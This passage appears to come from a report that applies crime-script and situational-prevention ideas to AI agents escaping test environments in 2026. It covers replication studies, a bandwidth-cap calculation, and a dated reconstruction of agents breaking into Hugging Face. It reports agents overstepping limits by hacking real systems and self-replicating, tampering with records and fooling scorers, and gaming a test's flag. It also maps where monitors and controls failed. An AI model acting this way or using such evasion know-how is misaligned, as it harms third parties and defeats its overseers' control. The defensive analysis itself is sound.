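The remote-action track is easier because the developer provides the hardware, the electricity and the running model. Even perfect protection of the weight file would not block this track. The developer has to run the model to get any use from it, and if one of the model's tools reaches the internet, the agent may be able to break into another organisation or copy its data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), this year's first real but limited loss-of-control incidents all began with systems that AI companies were using internally. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents were working on an evaluation, with no human attacker directing them (*Replication of Agentic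 Security Events*, 2026).

On the human track, the agent may do nothing until the escape is over. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue human or a rogue AI could copy and distribute the weights without authorisation, so some protections for the file work against both. These protections are irrelevant when a developer deliberately publishes the weights, as many do. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model and run it as an agent. If they use their own hardware, the last scene loses most of its guardians. Bollinger and colleagues point out that such an agent has no billing relationship with anyone, and no third party can see what it is doing.

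Risk assessors already treat some of these tracks separately. METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment" as two of nine pathways to catastrophe.

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could be on anyone's machines, including rented servers abroad or the developer's own servers, among thousands of authorised agents. The definition excludes some escapes. If a developer starts an agent and it breaks into another company's systems during its task, it doesn't count as a rogue deployment because people know it is running, even though they don't know what it is doing.

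Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The assessment relied on the companies' cooperation, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice.

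### How well models can copy themselves

One way to test self-replication is to give a model access to a new machine and check only whether it can set up a copy of itself there. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, built mainly on open-weight models, with ten attempts each. They told each system to replicate itself but didn't explain how. The target was a separate software environment on the same physical server, with only basic programs installed. The system had to transfer the files, install whatever was missing, and start a copy that answered requests without depending on the original.

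Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Larger models generally did better, with the success rate rising from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. These results show that copying was within reach of models anyone could download in early 2025, but not that a model could have found a suitable machine or broken into it.

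RepliBench, the benchmark behind AISI's results on obtaining money and computing power, covers more of the script. Its 20 groups of tasks involve obtaining weights and computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. AISI reports results for 11 of the groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages. RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a model could do well without being able to perform the whole sequence. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to unprompted.

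### Adding the break-in

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) combined these steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a server, find a login there and set up a complete working copy of a model along with its agent software. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. The table gives results for six of the ten models they tested.

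| Model | What it copied | Refused | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 19% | 33% | 27% |

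The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because their own weights were on their developers' servers, which the agents had no access to. The 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break into an easy target and install another company's model. Comparisons between the Claude or GPT models and Qwen are also rough, because the Qwen models used different agent software and split the work between two agents.

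The improvement within each family is more informative, since the task stayed the same. Claude improved largely in the later scenes. Claude Opus 4.5, released between the two versions in the table, got the weights onto the target in 86 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, but ended up with a working copy in only 16 percent. Far fewer of Opus 4.6's runs failed between these two steps. An analyst who had treated the difficulty of installing a model as a natural obstacle would have had to revise the script within three months.

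Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first machine. It broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there, which went on to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

The researchers had made the break-in easy. Each target had one simple, common security flaw, none of the usual defensive layers, and a login stored where an intruder could find it. The agent also had the target's address, and the target had graphics processors powerful enough to run the model, which most servers on the internet lack. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not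 test this step.

A study published a month later did without part of this help. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next, and used an open-weight model to plan its attacks. The model ran on machines the worm had taken over, so no AI company could cut it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of fifteen week-long experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of them, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Guan and colleagues had filled the network with vulnerable machines, but the worm had to choose its own way into each one. Because people built and released the worm, the study is evidence about the human track.

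Copies may eventually need much less powerful hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap internet-connected devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

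Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) explains that the tests left out some security steps. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) say that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and deny that the experiments show self-replication. The objection is fair for the small devices, because a copy controlled by a model in a data centre stops when someone shuts that model down. But Zhou and Freeman presented replication on such devices as a forecast, and their results for individual steps give that forecast some support.

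### Being told to replicate and choosing to

All these tests measure ability. The people running them asked for a copy or built a system to make one, so the tests don't cover the first scene, the reason to leave. Air and colleagues also distinguish a system's capability to replicate from its propensity to do so.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came closer to testing propensity. They put 21 model variants, all from 2024 and 2025, in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed as one pool. Without mentioning copying, they told each agent that its "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available, and that it "must take appropriate measures" if the number of running instances fell. An automated process then kept shutting instances down to save resources.

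Most models responded by starting more instances of the same service, which the process kept removing. To escape it, an agent had to create a separate service that the process didn't control. Fourteen of the 21 variants never did this. The other seven did it in 10 to 70 percent of attempts, and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate.

These agents were given a task that required them to replicate, though nobody told them to do so. The experiment supports a modest form of the instrumental convergence argument, in which an ordinary instruction makes avoiding a shutdown useful and some agents then avoid it. It doesn't show that the agents valued their own survival. Liu and colleagues call one milestone "intent activation", but the log they print for a successful run is a list of commands, and the intent is their interpretation. The escape was also limited, because the new service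 ran on the same cluster, where an administrator could have deleted it.

Other experiments gave models a stronger reason to escape. Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task in a setting that revealed a plan to shut them down, and report cases in which a system copied itself elsewhere without being told to. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the test scenario, the model exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. By contrast, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025.

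An agent's reason to escape seems to depend heavily on its setting, much as Wortley argued for people in prisons and pubs. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the shutdown process acted as a precipitator, and the instructions made matters worse by leaving no acceptable way to let the service stop. A developer could rewrite the task so that a shutdown by the operator counts as a proper ending. This perceptual measure may fail with some models, but removing the agent's permission to create new services would have stopped this escape however the model interpreted its task.

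### A cap on uploads

A developer can also make the weights physically slow to remove by limiting how fast data can leave the network that holds them. If the file has S bytes and the cap is r bits per second, the whole file needs at least

t = 8S / r

seconds to leave, because a byte has eight bits. The largest model that Liu and colleagues list has 1,000 billion parameters, which take up about 1 terabyte at one byte each. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, the calculation is

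t = (8 × 10¹²) / 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

The cap is a physical measure, like a car immobiliser, and it also gives guardians time to act. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. In that time, about 11 percent of the terabyte file could get out, and an incomplete weight file generally can't be used to run the model. The cap protects smaller models much less. The Qwen3.5 files in their experiment came to about 119 gigabytes, which would take 11 days to get out, so a defender who detected the intruder in the median time would have only a day left to stop the transfer.

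The cap must apply to all outgoing connections combined. If each of a hundred connections had its own cap of 1 megabit per second, the terabyte could be sent out in about 22 hours. The developer's business may also need more capacity. One megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text, enough for roughly 300 customers at once if each receives 400 characters per second. A service with millions of users would need a much higher limit, and at 1 gigabit per second the file could be sent out in a little over two hours. A tight cap is therefore more practical for research and testing networks than for machines that serve the public.

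Even a tight cap does little on the other two tracks, because an employee can carry a disk out of the building and some models' weights are already public. An agent also may not need its own weights. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent had the target download Qwen's weights from a public website instead of sending them from its own machine. An agent running on a closely guarded model could in principle set up a public model outside in the same way and pass on its instructions, although the substitute might be less capable.

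On the remote-action track, an agent can send a 1,000-character command in less than a hundredth of a second at 1 megabit per second. The same connection can carry more than 10 gigabytes a day, which is ample for stolen passwords or customer records. To block this track, a developer has to control which outside systems the agent can reach and what its logins allow it to do there. The developer can still switch the agent off if someone notices in time, an advantage it loses once an agent has taken its weights elsewhere.

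## The 2026 escapes from test environments, written as a script

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face followed the remote-action track and ended before anyone at OpenAI linked it to the company's agents. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have published detailed timelines. An analyst can use these to write the attack scene by scene, mark where someone could have stopped it, and compare it with the hypothetical escape script and with other escapes that became known in 2026.

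### The test and its investigators

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access. To measure the most they could do, it also left off the filters that normally keep its models from doing dangerous cyber work. The agents could still install software from a package service, an internal store that fetched programs from the internet. Many sandboxes shared this service.

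OpenAI published its account in a technical report on 26 August 2026, after asking outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. It drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits.

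OpenAI defined what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from cases they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used free credits for OpenAI's models that they value at about $400,000. They also acknowledge that, while editing, they considered that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

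Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident they would have detected any. Some of the attacking agents had also tampered with records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale tests of this.

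Evidence from outside this analysis also supports its outline of the attack. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the two companies discovered that their separate investigations had found some of the same credentials and the same outside storage account. Smaller details are less certain. For example, OpenAI counts 14 working credentials that an agent found on 10 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two.

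### The attack in dated scenes

The first scene took place during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried to make the package service fetch them, failed, and left a file on the service. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note there asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the package service became a message board. The agents didn't have to break in to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the service to make it send requests to the internet for them.

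On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym became administrators of the service by using a previously unknown flaw in how it issued logins. They created accounts for themselves and, over the following week, installed scripts that let them run commands on the service.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. Staff who investigated on 5 July found an unauthorised account and took the service offline. They removed the shared login from new work, closed the known route to administrator access and had a rebuilt service running early on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

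Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July. By that evening they had found a new way to leave messages on the package service. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents used the board between then and 13 July, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

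On 9 July, agents took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held clues to how the test was scored.

Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential settings, including further credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran the first command on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that were active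 on the message board at the time.

Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped together at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

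OpenAI still had not linked the intrusion to its tests. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on its own systems. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They notified Hugging Face that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

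### Where someone could have stopped it

Each scene offered at least one intervention point, and a safeguard was present at most of them.

| Scene | Intervention point | Measure present | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes between agents, from 12 May | Give each agent separate storage and its own login | Sandboxes meant to isolate agents from one another | A shared login let agents read each other's notes |
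| Administrator access, from 26 June | Stop the run and find out what the agents have reached | Network monitoring | It raised an alert on 27 June, but staff let the run continue |
| Outage and repairs, 4 to 7 July | Suspend tests until staff understand what the agents were doing | Outage alert, repairs, rebuilt service | One route closed, but tests resumed on 7 July |
| Internet access, from 8 July | Let the package service contact only approved sites | Controls on outgoing connections | Agents went through the package service instead |
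| Exposed credentials, 10 July | Cancel credentials that appear in public | None reported | The credentials still worked |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Limit what one server's credentials can open | Hugging Face's network protections | Agents got around them, until Hugging Face cut off access |
| Recognition, 19 and 20 July | Stop all related runs at the first alert | Monitoring of logins | Staff began stopping runs five and a half hours later |

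The alert on 27 June was the clearest missed chance. OpenAI's monitoring tool had detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The detection had worked, but instead of acting as guardians, the responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

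Stopping that run would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to runs launched from 7 July onwards. A fuller investigation might have prevented it. An internal team had already seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the problem as a break-in at one service, repaired it and restarted the tests. If they had known what the internal team had seen, they would have had a good reason to delay the restart.

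On 19 July, staff decided to stop the tests, but responders only began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took over a machine in one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also developing a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

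OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, and it gives no figure for false alarms. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

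Customers' versions of the models come with extra instructions and software that steer them away from harmful actions. When OpenAI added these safeguards to ExploitGym after the attack, it found that they could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents might still break in when tens of thousands take a test, so the safeguards would not replace a secure sandbox.

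Hindsight makes all these chances look clearer than they were. On 27 June, responders were looking at a test in which agents were supposed to practise hacking, so a network scan may not have seemed alarming. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff received that month and rightly ignored. An analyst working backwards from a known attack will pick out the signals that pointed to it and may never see the false alarms. Still, OpenAI concludes that some of the early signals should have prompted an earlier response.

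### Whether the repairs displaced the agents

The events of early July look like a clear case of displacement. OpenAI closed one route on 5 and 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents got through by another route. They also began leaving messages in folder names instead of in files.

It is harder to show that the agents changed course because of the repairs. The runs that led to the attack began after the repairs, so most of the agents in them had probably never used the old route. But OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a model trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. During training, the model may have learned to look for such openings in general. If so, its agents might have found the new route even without the repairs.

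The repairs also concentrated on administrator access. They closed that route, but the agents had reached the internet by getting the package service to fetch things for them, and the rebuilt service could still do this. OpenAI had restricted the kinds of request the service would accept, but the agents found a flaw that the restrictions didn't cover. This was partly displacement, which suggests that agents will keep finding new routes, and partly an incomplete repair, which suggests that OpenAI should have removed the service's connection to the internet.

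The repairs delayed the agents, who tried to become administrators of the rebuilt service on 9 July but did not succeed until 13 July. By then they had already broken into Hugging Face. That attack needed internet access, a base outside OpenAI and working credentials, none of which depended on administrator rights over the package service. OpenAI's responders had therefore put their strongest block on a step that the agents could skip. A crime script should treat the events of 26 June as a side track, because the later scenes did not require them, even though a chronology lists them as an early stage of the attack.

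A clearer example of displacement occurred within a single run on 9 July. An agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then went through the package service. This example is clearer because the agent and its aim stayed the same after the block, and the order of events is known. Hugging Face's staff saw something similar. In a passage that Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his weblog, they single out how quickly agents replace a failed path.

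OpenAI made much wider changes after July, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox again in September. The changes had not been enough, and OpenAI paused training again. This could be displacement on a larger scale, but to tell, we would need to know whether the agents first tried a route that the changes blocked or found one that the changes never covered.

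### Tests with a way out already open

In most of the other escapes from cybersecurity tests, agents didn't have to break out. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which hosted the tests, had left the connection open.

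In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude couldn't reach the fictional target and attacked the real company instead, getting into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

The remaining run contained a small acquisition script. Claude wanted to publish a malicious software package on a public website. It needed an account, an email address for the account and a phone number for the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, and eventually found an email provider that did not require a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its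 systems.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false information in the instructions supports this view, since a model that believes it is in an exercise has some reason to treat every target as part of that exercise. But in each of the first four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and continued. In the run with 9,000 targets, a newer model realised it had reached a real system and stopped. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

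Irregular was also involved in cases at three other companies. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a weakness at another company after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. According to Willison, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as a fictional target, as in Anthropic's case. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May by guessing passwords or using credentials it found publicly available. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined the company was real.

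The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is less well documented. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* (2026) carries a Reuters story in which the research firm Frontier Security says the model got past a sandbox developed by AISI. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and reports no direct harm. Its AI-generated summary also places the tests in the UK, but Reuters says only that AISI developed the sandbox. The case is evidence that a model could use a gap in a widely available sandbox, but it provides little information about what a model would do next.

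Unlike in the other cases, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. GPT-5.6 Sol took such action in one of its 35 runs and the other five models in none of their 44, which leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about a fifth. These rates apply to one difficult evaluation, in which some of the instructions wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

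In the most serious of these runs, an agent invented people to get its malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring then detected data leaving through a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had far fewer runs to stop than OpenAI, but it also stopped them without waiting to learn how far the problem had spread. The failure came before the alert, because the monitoring had not been designed to watch the test and detected the activity only after it had happened.

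### Escapes outside cybersecurity tests

An agent can overstep even when its task doesn't involve hacking. An AI Incident Database entry for 18 June 2026 describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. The blocks were a warning that access was not allowed, and the agent's task gave it no reason to think that breaking in was part of the exercise.

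Other OpenAI agents, which had internet access for research tasks, used public wikis as message boards. Willison describes thousands of messages over several weeks. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found that OpenAI's agents had edited test pages on its sites and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool there. These agents recreated one scene of the Hugging Face attack in a different setting, without the package service.

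The public record of such cases is incomplete. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) explains that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki before Reuters reported it. Google had known about Gemini's intrusions since July but disclosed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six further incidents that month under a new disclosure framework. The number of known cases therefore reflects who searched their records and who chose to publish more than it reflects how often agents escape.

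### Which scenes recur

The table compares the cybersecurity tests for which there is enough information.

| Case | Way out | Actions outside | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared service | Used exposed credentials, ran code on servers, copied private data | Many runs stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face cut off the rest |
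| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Exploited weak passwords and other basic flaws, published a malicious package | One model stopped itself; a website removed the package |
| AISI | Opened on purpose | Proposed malicious code, used false identities | A maintainer refused the code; AISI stopped the runs |
| Google | Test run by Irregular; details not reported | Guessed passwords, used credentials found in public | The model stopped each time |
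| Meta | Left open by mistake | Exploited a weakness at another company | Not reported |

In every case the agents had a path to the internet, though only OpenAI's agents had to make their own, by chaining together previously unknown flaws. The next scene, gaining a foothold outside, often depended on ordinary weaknesses, such as guessable passwords or credentials left in public. The owners of the affected systems can fix these without knowing anything about AI.

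Several cases also began with a task that was blocked or seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Claude turned to real companies after failing to reach fictional ones, and some of AISI's agents wrongly believed no permitted solution existed. But AISI notes that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed.

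Planting code for someone else to run also recurs beyond Anthropic's case. AISI's agent tried to do this through a public software project. On OpenAI's own systems, an agent replaced a trusted software image with one it controlled, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other process ran it. The invented people appear only in AISI's account, and a message board used by hundreds of agents appears only in OpenAI's incidents.

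These cases are not independent. Incidents at four companies came from Irregular's tests, and Mythos 5 was responsible for both the malicious package in Anthropic's tests and most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect one company's configuration errors and the tendencies of one model.

The cases require two changes to the hypothetical escape script. Its first scene gives the agent a reason to leave, but in several of Anthropic's runs Claude had none, because it believed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. These runs belong on a separate track, in which the agent leaves the test environment because a boundary is missing or the agent doesn't recognise it. On this track, it would help more to check before each test that the sandbox is closed, and to tell the agent exactly which systems it may touch, than to make tasks less frustrating.

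The script's last two scenes also fit badly. No published account describes a model copying its weights to an outside machine, so the working copy is missing, as expected on the remote-action track. In these cases, the material that agents left behind was often what lasted, whereas the hypothetical script assumes that an escaped agent keeps running. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack on the package service and used them to become administrators again. In AISI's tests, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created. Clearing up between runs is therefore an intervention point that the original script lacked, because the aftermath of one run became preparation for the next.

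## Where assumptions about motive and deterrence break down

Criminologists designed the 25 techniques of situational prevention for people, who get tired, worry about capture, want money or excitement, lose their tempers and have consciences. It is far from clear which of these traits have an equivalent in an AI agent. Some techniques don't depend on these traits, but others work only if the offender has a particular one.

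| Aim | What has to be true of the offender |
|---|---|
| More effort | Nothing, if the barrier holds. If it only slows the offender down, the offender must be willing to give up |
| More risk | The offender expects detection and wants to avoid it, unless someone can step in before the offence is complete |
| Less reward | The offender wants the thing that the measure removes or spoils |
| Fewer provocations | Something in the setting moves the offender to act |
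| Fewer excuses | Rules and reminders affect what the offender chooses to do |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an unusual chance to check these conditions, because the transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues included the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Burglars leave no such record of their reasoning. The notes don't prove what caused an action, because a model may leave out a consideration or rationalise a choice. But if an agent wrote that something was out of bounds and then did it anyway, it is reasonable to say that the agent knew it was out of bounds.

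### Barriers and persistence

When nobody understands an offender, the best measure is a barrier the offender can't get past. After its own July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Many barriers only slow an offender down, which is often enough to deter people. An occasional joyrider will pass over a car that has an immobiliser, even though a specialist could start it. But OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Agents were more likely to use the message board and take part in the attack when the task was harder and when they could reason about it for longer.

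The amount of reasoning a developer allows an agent limits how long it can persist. OpenAI had set some of these limits far above what its customers get, to measure the most its models could do. A lower limit restrains an agent whatever its motive, and burglary prevention has no real equivalent. But it also cuts short legitimate work on hard problems, so it suits some tasks better than others.

A barrier can also give an agent a reason to look for a way around it. During training, OpenAI's models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. Wortley warned that conspicuous controls can provoke people in a similar way. Developers need not leave the internet connected for this reason, but they can at least tell an agent whether it has met a deliberate restriction or a fault, since it may be unable to tell the difference.

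### An examiner that did not exist

The agents taking ExploitGym had little need to attack anyone. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. OpenAI checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks.

The agents believed otherwise. Their instructions told them to use one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. In a note, Wijk and colleagues mention that agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task, because they thought seeing it would disqualify them.

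The imagined scorer worked like a dummy security camera. It deterred many agents from handing in the calculated flag, which would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. But it also led them to spend days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. A false belief about surveillance caused displacement from a minor form of cheating to a much more serious one.

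The agents' efforts at concealment had the same purpose. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they were trying to trick the scorer rather than a person. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too.

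The agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks at both companies, mostly when a check blocked their next move. They seldom wrote about hiding from people. The clearest examples were harmless-sounding labels on malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed stronger cases, and successful concealment is hard to find.

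These agents gave great weight to the risk of detection when it would make them fail the task. One agent had prepared a script to interfere with the scoring of its own submission. It estimated that the script would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might ruin the submission in more than 20 percent, and it removed the script minutes before finishing. The rational choice perspective predicts this kind of calculation, but the agent's calculation did not include the risk of being caught by staff.

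A security camera that doesn't affect the score would probably not have deterred such an agent. Monitoring can still work by stopping the action. OpenAI offers customers a system called auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent can carry them out. Preliminary experiments on runs from the attack suggest that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This can work even if the agent doesn't fear the reviewer, but the reviewer has to recognise what the agent is doing, which may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

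### What the agents wanted

To reduce the reward of an offence, a planner has to know what the offender values. A company like Hugging Face would expect thieves to want customers' data, passwords or unreleased models. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour and label their reasons, and most attackers had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
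|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers matter less than their order. In the analysis, the main reason was the scorer for about 60 percent of attackers and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

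The agents were looking for clues to how another company grades a test, which no sensible list of Hugging Face's most valuable assets would have put first. They often had no clear account of how the attack would help and only hoped to find something useful. Defenders can't easily remove or spoil a reward that the offender hasn't identified.

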